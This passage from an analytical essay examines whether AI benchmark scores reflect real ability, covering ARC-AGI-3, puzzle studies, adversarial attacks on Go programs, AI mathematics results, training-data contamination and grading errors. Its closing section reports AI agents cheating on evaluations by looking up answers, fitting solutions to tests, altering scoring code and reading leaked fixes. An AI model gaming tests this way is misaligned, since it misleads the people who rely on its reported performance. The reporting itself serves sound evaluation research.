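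The failures did not last. The table gives scores from two setups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, the developer's own software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

| Model | Standard setup (%) | Reasoning preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 38.3 |
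| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

The 38.3% is OpenAI's own measurement, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The GPT-6 Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the last three rows come from the December results reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Chollet accepts settings that preserve reasoning as long as nobody built them for the benchmark and every customer can use them. The second column also seems the fairer comparison with people, who can remember their reasoning from the previous move.

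The foundation has also loosened its human baseline. At launch the baseline was the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation now compares Astra with the median player who finished the level. Changes in scoring can matter, since Opus 4.6's published score rose from 0.25% to 0.5% between the March and April versions of the report, but they can't account for a rise from under 1% to 81%. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

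Models took about five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1, under a year and a half on ARC-AGI-2, and about six months on ARC-AGI-3. The time probably fell both because models became much better at working out new rules and because developers practised on similar puzzles until the puzzles were no longer new.

The foundation believes that leading models had trained on many puzzles like those in the first two versions. While solving ARC-AGI-2 tasks, Gemini 3 used the benchmark's mapping of numbers to colours, although the prompt never mentioned it. A model can also score well on the oldest version without general ability. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with only 75 million parameters that learned from ARC data alone, in about four hours on one graphics processor. It solved about 76% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, but only 17% in ARC-AGI-2.

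Practice may explain part of the gains on ARC-AGI-3 too, since Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than its predecessor on a Witness game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

But the games that count towards the official ARC-AGI-3 score are private, and the foundation deliberately made them different from the public ones. Practising on the public games could teach a model to test the controls and keep good notes, but not the rules of a game it had never seen. A near-perfect score on 55 such private games is hard to reconcile with the claim that models cannot learn a new rule from a few observations. The score is much weaker evidence about tasks without fixed rules and a definite way to win. The foundation says much the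 same, and plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether models can create new ideas.

### The Illusion of Thinking

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested models on larger versions of four familiar puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 moves for five disks and 1,023 for ten. In another, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. A simulator checked every move.

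The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Reasoning before answering brought little or no benefit on the smallest puzzles but helped a lot on medium-sized ones. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero with or without reasoning. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference. The Apple researchers concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve problems.

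The best-known reply, Alex Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), listed an AI model as co-author, and Lawsen later described it as partly a joke. Its objections still deserve an answer. One is that a long solution may not fit within a model's output limit. This is true of the largest towers, since 15 disks need 32,767 moves. But at roughly ten tokens a move, the solution for ten disks takes about 10,000 tokens, well under the limit of 64,000. A model that also wrote out every move in its reasoning would need more, but the limit probably doesn't explain the whole collapse.

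Lawsen also pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. This was a bad mistake, but it doesn't explain the failures on smaller versions, which do have solutions. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the experiments and found that models easily solved very large river puzzles when a solution existed, but still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks.

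Models solved the 15-disk tower when Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves. *Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models did much better with a Python interpreter and somewhere to store intermediate results. The model still has to find the method and express it exactly, though sceptics may object that the computer then does the work. Few people would write out a thousand moves by hand if they could write ten lines of code instead.

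The Apple results are good evidence that the models of early 2025 could not carry out long procedures without making mistakes. They provide little evidence about how those models handle new problems, because the Tower of Hanoi and its solution appear in many programming textbooks.

### Gaps in superhuman Go programs

Go is a more controlled case. The program KataGo plays the board game far better than any human, and it learned mainly by playing millions of games against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported that a second program, trained only to beat KataGo, won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength. The second program loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by steering the game towards an unusual ring-shaped formation, which KataGo misjudges until it is too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur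 who worked on the research, learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

KataGo had presumably met few such positions while training against itself, so it played them badly. Its developers then trained it on examples of the attack. A follow-up study, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), tested this defence and two others, and new attackers beat all three.

These gaps almost never matter in ordinary games, and finding them took a dedicated search. They show that a system can perform very well on average and still fail in ways a beginner would avoid, but they do not show how common such failures are in language models. They also suggest that training on examples of known failures may not remove the others, which matter most where someone has a reason to look for them.

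### Open problems in mathematics and computer science

By 2025, models were very good at mathematics problems with known answers. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that several solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Their early successes with open problems were less convincing. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes how some of the first "solutions" to problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős turned out to be answers the models had found in old papers.

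In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a problem open since 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, human researchers adapted the proof technique within a week to disprove another major conjecture.

Much larger results followed on October 6, when OpenAI released solutions to 372 of about 4,000 problems it had given to an unreleased model. In *New Math from OpenAI*, Mowshowitz counts 90 of the 500 most prominent open problems in mathematics among them and reports that most solutions took a single prompt and about three hours of compute. One result was a method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 arithmetic steps, a major advance in theoretical computer science. In November, Levent Alpöge,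 a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Others soon confirmed that the proof passed a computer check, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*

Companies choose which successes to announce, so it helps to compare them with a list that someone else ranked. Mowshowitz's count of 90 out of 500 uses a ranking from Proof of Atlas, not OpenAI. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a faster way to multiply matrices are not counterexamples, which weakens the suspicion that AI mostly finds counterexamples, a task that could require more searching than understanding.

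These results refute the strong form of the interpolation argument. Mathematicians had chosen the problems long before the models existed, and experts had already tried the methods they knew.

The physicist and mathematician Peter Woit, in *Slopocalypse*, objects that some of OpenAI's October proofs were wrong, and asks whether the model had access to mathematicians' private work. OpenAI did withdraw three of the 722 manuscripts, and none of those three had a computer-checked proof. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that 127 of the 372 solutions had such a proof. Unpublished drafts might explain a few results, but it is hard to believe that mathematicians had solved hundreds of famous problems without publishing the solutions.

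Many of the proofs probably recombine known techniques, as do most proofs by people. A sceptic can also object that this is interpolation, but if it is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then calling it interpolation is no longer a reason to expect models to fail on new problems.

The weaker objection that models' ability is uneven and hard to predict still holds. OpenAI's model solved about 9% of the problems it tried, and the company has not released data on the ones it failed. In August, a commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI wrote that AI had solved only 3 of the 50 problems in FrontierMath's collection of open problems, mostly the less interesting ones.

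Mathematics also suits these systems unusually well, because models are trained on a great deal of it and a computer can check a proof. The ARC Prize Foundation made the narrower claim that reasoning models succeed under exactly these two conditions. The solved problems refute the broader claim but are consistent with this one. Results in fields without a quick check, such as most office and laboratory work, would test it better.

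### How the forecasts turned out

Sceptics' predictions have been least accurate when they named a specific task. In January 2022 LeCun argued that no text-trained model, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. ChatGPT could answer such questions within a year. The ARC Prize Foundation expected AI to keep needing more actions than people in its games, but acknowledged six months after launch that Astra had proved otherwise. In 2022 Marcus offered a bet on several things that AI would not do by 2029, including turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. OpenAI's models now do this for many of their own proofs, although Marcus's condition covered arbitrary proofs from the literature. His predictions about other tasks, such as working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, look much safer.

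Some forecasters who expected fast progress were still too cautious about mathematics. In early 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at about 8%, and his fellow researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky put it at at least 16%. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, came closer in 2025 when he said in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that AI would sweep through large numbers of conjectures within a few years. Hundreds were settled within about a year. When the record on ARC-AGI-3 was still 7.8%, Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that extending the trend line would put the benchmark's saturation at the end of 2026, which proved about right.

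Optimists' predictions about jobs and machines in the physical world have been much less accurate. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Also in 2016, Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but it did not.

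These forecasts are well known, and people remember the bold ones, so they aren't a fair sample. Still, the sceptics were wrong mostly about puzzles and mathematics, where a model can try many times and check its answer, while the optimists were wrong mostly about work where a rare mistake can injure someone. The mathematician Daniel Litt suggested in an interview with Epoch AI that AI's mathematical abilities could stay uneven for a long time. His forecast is compatible with everything models proved in 2026, which also makes it hard to refute unless developers publish the problems their models fail to solve.

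## How much of a benchmark gain comes from having seen the test?

A model cannot have memorised the answer to an open problem, but most scores that people cite as evidence of steady growth come from public tests with known answers. Developers train models on internet text, which includes many of those tests. Contamination, the presence of test questions or close equivalents in training data, can raise a score without a matching rise in ability.

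Suppose 20% of a benchmark's questions have near-copies in the training data. The model answers 95% of those correctly and 70% of the rest, so its score is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 70 = 75%. If it would have answered 70% of the copied questions correctly without having seen them, contamination has inflated the score by five points. In general, if c is the share of copied questions and a is accuracy, then

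$$\text{inflation} = c\,(a_{\text{copied}} - a_{\text{rest}})$$

This assumes that the copied questions were no easier than the rest, and that seeing them didn't help with the rest. If the model would have got 85% of the copied questions right anyway, the inflation is only two points. If it would have scored 60% on both the copied questions and the rest without seeing the copies, and seeing them raised its accuracy on the rest to 70%, the inflation is 15 points. Strong models also have less to gain, since one that would score 95% without the copies can gain at most five points from them.

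### How test questions reach training data

The simplest way for a model to see a test is through a verbatim copy in its training data. People post benchmarks and their solutions online, and developers collect them along with other text. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives an example from ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a Baidu model that has only been pretrained. Given one problem from the programming test HumanEval, the model wrote an answer and then continued with the next four problems in the test, in order, with their reference solutions. It also reproduced a misspelling of "example".

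Developers usually filter their training data by looking for long runs of words that also occur in a test, so a paraphrased test question can get past the filter. Synthetic data, which models write for other models to learn from, may also contain versions of test questions without anyone intending it, if the model that wrote the data has seen the test. Outsiders can seldom measure this contamination, because the largest developers don't publish their training data.

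Developers can also train on new tasks that are typical of a test. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) counts this as contamination if the training examples come from roughly the same distribution as the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls it "benchmaxxing" and treats it as separate from contamination. Keeping the two separate seems better, because a model that has practised on thousands of similar problems may be good at them. The score misleads only if people take it as evidence of a broader ability.

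### Soft contamination in Olmo 3

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for paraphrases of test questions in the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and a random 1% of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. They converted each passage and test question into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then found the passages closest to each question. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each of these passages was a semantic duplicate, meaning that a model that learned to solve it could also solve the test question. A stronger model rechecked the duplicates Gemini identified.

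Every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems. The search found none for MuSR, which consists of long reasoning puzzles such as murder mysteries. It also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in data that Olmo's developers had used for reinforcement learning. The developers have since corrected this. Standard filters together removed only 11% of the semantic duplicates for CodeForces and 0.6% of those for MBPP.

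The MBPP result is secure, because about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates, far more than the judge's errors could explain. The CodeForces figure is less certain, because Gemini wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates in a hand-checked sample. With 100 or more candidates per problem, even a much lower error rate after rechecking could produce false matches for many problems. But the search covered only a small part of the pretraining data, so it must have missed some real duplicates.

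Finding duplicates doesn't show that they raised scores. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which most programmers have seen before too. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore split three benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark to see how far any gain spread. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with a range where they tried several kinds of rewriting.

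| Benchmark and extra training | Before | Half with duplicates | Other half | Related benchmark, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
| MuSR, rewritten | 66.0 | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3 → 28.3–29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, rewritten | 36.9 | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 50.1 → 49.3–50.7 |
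| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
| MBPP, rewritten | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, so the model must have learned something about the type of puzzle and can't simply have been recalling answers. Training on passages that were only similar to the test questions did not have this effect. Spiesberger and colleagues call the result shallow generalisation because the gain extended to the rest of the benchmark but not to the related benchmark.

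The evidence that the gain was shallow is weak, as they partly acknowledge. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the benchmark they paired with MuSR, so that benchmark could hardly have shown a modest improvement. The one they paired with ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, asks science questions. MBPP and HumanEval are the only closely matched pair, and training on rewritten exercises from one raised the score on the other by 12 points, which looks a lot like learning to program. The training examples also included worked reasoning by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, so Olmo 3 may have learned a better method as well as the content of the test.

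Those gains came from training only on duplicates. To make the training data more realistic, the researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with rewritten MuSR puzzles, four for each question in one half of the test. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 and two Qwen models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than the same models trained on clean data, though in Olmo 3's case this was partly because the clean version got worse during training. The rate of four duplicates of each question per 10,000 examples is an estimate for MBPP, a set of beginners' programming exercises, and MuSR had no duplicates in the real data. The experiment therefore shows what could happen if duplicates of a reasoning test were as common in training data as duplicates of MBPP, which is likely to be true of few tests.

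### How many copies does it take?

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on data that contained between zero and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Models trained on up to about ten copies scored hardly better than models that had seen none. At about 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. The whole gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

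Loss was far more sensitive to contamination than the score was. One copy of the test in the training data was enough to push most models' loss on it below E, the part of the error that no amount of compute can remove under the scaling law. Predicting each token slightly better isn't enough to score a point, because the model has to reproduce a long solution without going wrong.

Further training on fresh text reduced the advantage, which suggests that a few copies of the test matter little in a model trained on trillions of tokens. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and the largest tested had only 344 million parameters. It is hard to say which effect is stronger at the size of current models.

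*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) found gains that did survive rewording. Singh wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers, where the right answer depended on a private fact that no one could work out from the task. Singh then trained two copies of each model on the facts for opposite halves of the tasks, so for every task, one copy had been trained on the fact and the other hadn't. Training on the fact raised accuracy by 3 to 11 points, from a chance level of 25%. Paraphrasing the tasks left the gain almost unchanged, and changing their structure reduced it to between 3 and 6 points.

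The two results are compatible. Schaeffer's models had memorised long solutions word for word, whereas Singh's had learned short facts that still applied after a paraphrase. Singh's figures can't be used as estimates for real benchmarks, because they depend on how strong the training was and how often it repeated each fact. But they show that a model can pass a rewording test even when contamination accounts for part of its score.

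### New versions of old tests

Researchers who can't inspect a model's training data can write a new version of an old test, with different questions of the same kind and difficulty. If the model does much worse on the new version, part of its old score probably came from familiarity with the original questions. The classic example is GSM1k, a set of questions modelled on GSM8K, from *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). School arithmetic is now too easy to reveal much about the leading models.

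A newer test of this kind, MaxxBench, changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 programming tasks. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops of 13 and 16 points are large, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder.

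### Questions written after training

A model cannot have trained on questions written after its training ended. But new questions may be harder or easier than old ones, so a lower score on them doesn't prove that the model trained on the old ones. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by making the same change to old and new tasks and comparing its effects.

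The old tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public Python projects for models to fix. Chen and colleagues disguised the projects by renaming files and functions and by reordering and rewriting code, without changing what the software did. The success rates of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Renaming caused most of the drop, and rewording the problem descriptions caused almost none. In one case, a model took 37 actions to fix a bug in the original project and 217 to reach the same fix in the disguised one.

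They then disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. That model solved 17.3% of them with or without the disguise, whereas the disguise had lowered its score on the old tasks by 11.2 points. This suggests that the disguise removes familiarity without making the tasks harder. But 17.3% is only 19 tasks. If the disguise had cut the model's success rate by the same proportion as before, it would have solved four or five fewer, and chance alone could offset a difference that small. Testing a model that solves more tasks, on a larger set of new ones, would give much better evidence.

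Some of the lost points also reflect knowledge that is useful at work. A programmer who knows Django, a popular web framework, finds bugs in it faster than a newcomer, but would also slow down if someone renamed everything in it. So if the score is meant to predict work on well-known projects, the drop of 6 to 14 points probably overestimates the inflation. The drop is more relevant to a company with private code that no model has seen.

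### Statistical detection

Statistical detectors check the probabilities a model assigns to a text for signs that the text was in its training data. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three of these detectors on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The detectors gave the correct yes-or-no answer in 201 of 335 results (60%), compared with about half for random guessing.

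The first detector, LLM Dataset Inference, compares the suspect questions with similar questions that the model definitely wasn't trained on. It works well if the two sets are alike, but differences in style or difficulty can cause false positives. It wrongly flagged three versions of OLMo 2 as having trained on questions from MMLU and the reading test DROP. It also missed a medical question set that every medical model in the comparison had trained on.

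Post-Hoc Dataset Inference uses a small model to write the comparison text, but a typical benchmark is too short to train that model properly. CoDeC shows the model being tested other examples from the same dataset and treats a drop in its confidence as a sign of memorisation. CoDeC could roughly distinguish training data from unseen material, but it could not distinguish a benchmark's training questions from its test questions.

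*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) distinguishes invalid tests from tests that are too small to find an effect. A test is invalid if its comparison set doesn't match, and it can then wrongly suggest that a model has seen the benchmark. When a test is too small, its null result can be mistaken for evidence that the model hasn't seen the benchmark, even though the test would find nothing either way.

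Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is contaminated, and uses a detector that is right 60% of the time whether or not the model is contaminated. A positive result raises that chance to only 39%, and a negative result lowers it to 22%. Neither result is enough to accuse the developer of cheating or to clear it. A developer's statement that it filtered out overlapping text is also weak evidence, because the filters caught so few paraphrases in Olmo 3's data.

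A model's ability to recite a benchmark's contents is much better evidence that it has seen the test. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. Each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, partly because their tests required details missing from the instructions. If it solved all 31 from memory, they would account for about six percentage points of its score.

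*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports similar signs in Kimi K3.1 Pro. When asked to list its instructions for a task that involved harmonising a tune in the style of a Bach chorale, the model included four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden tests. Harmony textbooks give standard vocal ranges, so this example alone is weak evidence. But the model also mentioned apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks while solving them normally, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An earlier audit found that the model kept following such a rule after the task had changed to contradict it.

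Even when a model can recite a test question, this shows only that it has seen the question, not that it would otherwise have got it wrong. A developer that denies training on the test questions would have to let outsiders search its training data, including for paraphrases, to support that claim.

### Scores on unpublished problems

If leading models owed most of their scores to contamination, they should do badly on unpublished problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 such problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with web access and 46 without. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 27 with access and 25 without. Several of Astra's answers looked wrong at first, but the specialists found that the mistakes were in their own solutions.

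Many of the problems adapt a published calculation, for example by moving it from five dimensions to four. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature, since losing web access made so little difference. But the original formulas give the wrong answer to the adapted problem. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, as a model relying on recall would, but Astra did not make this mistake.

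Leakage remains possible because some of the specialists had used AI tools to work out their solutions. Each model also had only one attempt at each problem, and a score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 89%. The exact figure is therefore doubtful, but leakage seems unlikely to explain most of it. The models may also have practised on similar calculations, but physicists train that way too.

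*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports larger differences between models. Five models solved between 49% and 68% of the problems that asked for a published derivation, and between 19% and 74% of those that changed the physical conditions. The two sets contain different problems, so the gap between them doesn't measure memorisation, but some models did much better than others under the changed conditions.

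Programming also provides some evidence. When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It had questioned models about both benchmarks and found fewer and milder signs of contamination on Pro, where no model could recite a complete fix. OpenAI later reported that the leading models' success rate on the public part of Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Those tasks are public too, so this is weaker evidence than the evidence from unpublished physics.

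### The size of the effect

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gives the broadest estimate for recent models. It tested four pretrained models on 20 public benchmarks, then recalculated each model's score after counting as wrong every question the model could recite. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base lost an average of 16.6 points and dropped from first place to last. MiMo-V2.5-Base lost 5.0 points, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 and Hy3-preview-Base 1.3.

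This method exaggerates the effect of the questions it catches, because it assumes that the model would otherwise have got them all wrong. In the worked example at the start, it would subtract 19 points to correct an inflation of five. On GSM8K, ERNIE scored 91.2% and could recite 80.1% of the questions. Marking those wrong cut its score to 17.2%. These figures imply that it answered about 92% of the recited questions correctly and 86% of the others, so the formula puts the inflation at about five points, not the 74 that this method subtracts. ERNIE may also have trained on questions it couldn't recite, in which case five is too low. Its average before the correction was five to seven points above those of the other three models, which is another rough guide to the inflation.

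On old public tests with short, fixed answers, contamination plausibly adds one or two points for a model with few copies of the test in its training data, and perhaps five to ten for a heavily contaminated one. For programming tasks from well-known public projects, results on the disguised versions suggest a gain of up to about 6 to 14 points, though mostly in smaller models. Gains of 20 points have appeared only when researchers trained a model on little besides the test, or on dozens of copies of it. Five or ten points can make a leaderboard's order meaningless when the leading models are close together, but could explain only a small part of a rise like the 57 points on SWE-bench Pro.

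## Are benchmarks graded, run and reported correctly?

A model's score can be wrong even if the model has never seen the test questions. The answer key may contain mistakes, the grader may reject a good answer or accept a bad one, the software that runs the test may fail, and the developer may publish only its best result. Some of these problems make scores too high, some make them too low, and others only make them less precise.

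### Wrong keys and ambiguous tasks

τ-bench is a test of customer service. An agent talks to a simulated customer, looks things up in a database and has to follow the company's policy. The airline version has 50 tasks, and Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of them, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found errors in 25 before they learned of the earlier audit. In nine tasks the answer key contradicted the airline's policy, in eight the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous, and in eight the database or the grading was wrong.

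A later release, τ³-bench, changed 29 of the 50 tasks. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) objects that the release left the ambiguous policy unchanged. Two tasks depend on the same clause, and under the new answer key, the agent must allow a workaround in one and refuse it in the other.

Errors like these mostly lower scores, because an agent that follows the policy correctly can fail. Removing the 25 flawed tasks raised the average rate at which agents completed a task five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%. However, Kirgis and colleagues started by looking for tasks that almost every agent failed, and removing such tasks raises the average whether or not they are flawed. An audit that starts from failures is also likely to miss mistakes that let agents pass.

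OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because of flawed tests as well as contamination. It audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and found serious flaws in 59.4% of those it audited. Its o3 model had failed to solve any of the 138 consistently over 64 runs. Over a third of the audited tasks had tests that required a detail the instructions didn't mention. In one, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another, the tests cover three bugs that the original programmers fixed at once, but the task description covers only one of them.

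The audit covered only tasks that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% it found flawed amount to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that could not guess the hidden requirements would score at most about 84%, and the best published score at the time was already 80.9%.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then withdrew the recommendation five months later. In a second audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by software agents and a researcher labelled 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and experienced engineers labelled 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. In one task, the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post about a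 separate audit of the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable.

A simple formula shows what broken tasks do to a score. If e is the share of broken tasks, a is the model's success rate on the sound ones and g is its success rate on the broken ones, then

$$\text{score} = (1-e)\,a + e\,g$$

If models fail all the broken tasks (g = 0), every score is too low by the same proportion, which makes progress look slower than it is. If 30% of tasks are broken (e = 30%), a model family that improves from 50% to 90% on the sound tasks appears to improve only from 35% to 63%.

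If 30% of the tasks in the public part of SWE-bench Pro are broken, a perfect model that failed all of them would score only 70%. The best models scored 80.3%, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those have tests so lax that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. To pass the others, a model has to guess the hidden requirement, remember the original fix or find a copy of it. A broken task can therefore lower a model's score, or raise it if the model has seen the answer.

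The largest corrections so far come from physics. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists review six benchmarks. They attributed 194 of 308 apparent errors to the questions or answer keys, 95 to the graders and 19 to the models. After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very hard test covering many academic fields, and from 32.3% to 87.5% on CritPt, a set of research-level problems.

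The HLE figure depends heavily on how the physicists corrected the benchmark. They reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, and dropped the 86 they judged flawed, which left 116 of the original 202. The model's original score was equivalent to about 95 right answers, and 95 out of 116 is 82%, so dropping the questions is enough to explain the whole rise. This is a fair correction if the 86 questions are flawed, but the physicists could see the model's answers when they made that judgement. They also did not check the answers marked correct, so any wrong answer that matched a wrong key still counts as right.

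CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 condensed matter problems, provides better evidence because the physicists checked every question, regardless of the model's answer. After they repaired 29 questions and dropped one, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grader. Many repairs across the benchmarks added a missing assumption. One CritPt problem, for example, required an energy but did not specify a convention, and two common conventions give answers that differ by a factor of four. A physicist would have asked which convention was meant, which a model taking the benchmark could not do.

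### When the grader is wrong

A grader can be a rule that compares answers, a set of software tests or another language model. Simple rules often reject correct answers. The grader for PHYBench, one of the six physics benchmarks, gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18. Ansari and colleagues attributed 40 of 56 apparent failures on that benchmark to the grader.

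*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found a similar problem in tests of agents that operate websites and office software. On WebArena, the grader had rejected acceptable work in 21.7% of the audited failures. On AssistantBench, 21.7% of the audited failures came from tasks that no longer worked, for example because a website now blocked automated visitors. The paper found no mistakes on WorkArena, where the grader checks the records that the agent was supposed to change. But it audited only 24 failures there, and finding no mistakes in so small a sample is compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%.

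Scoring errors affect well-known measurements. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in METR's HCAST task set that made Claude Sonnet 4.5's result 16% too low. Graders may also count a refusal as a failure, which lowers a cautious model's score even if it can do the task.

Other grading errors inflate scores. A grader that checks only the final result can pass an agent that never did the task. Kirgis and colleagues list agents that looked up answers online, wrote solutions that fitted only the tests, or altered the code that scored them. IQuest-Coder, a fairly small programming model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench for a few days. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that a developer then noticed the model had been reading the fixes in each project's later history, which the test environment contained.

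This kind of cheating is common. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* quotes a July 2026 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that every model it had tested for cheating tried to cheat. The blog post *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* describes ImpossibleBench, whose tests are deliberately wrong, so a model can pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed in 76% of cases. Its passes on ordinary benchmarks aren't necessarily fake at the same rate, because most ordinary tasks can be solved honestly.

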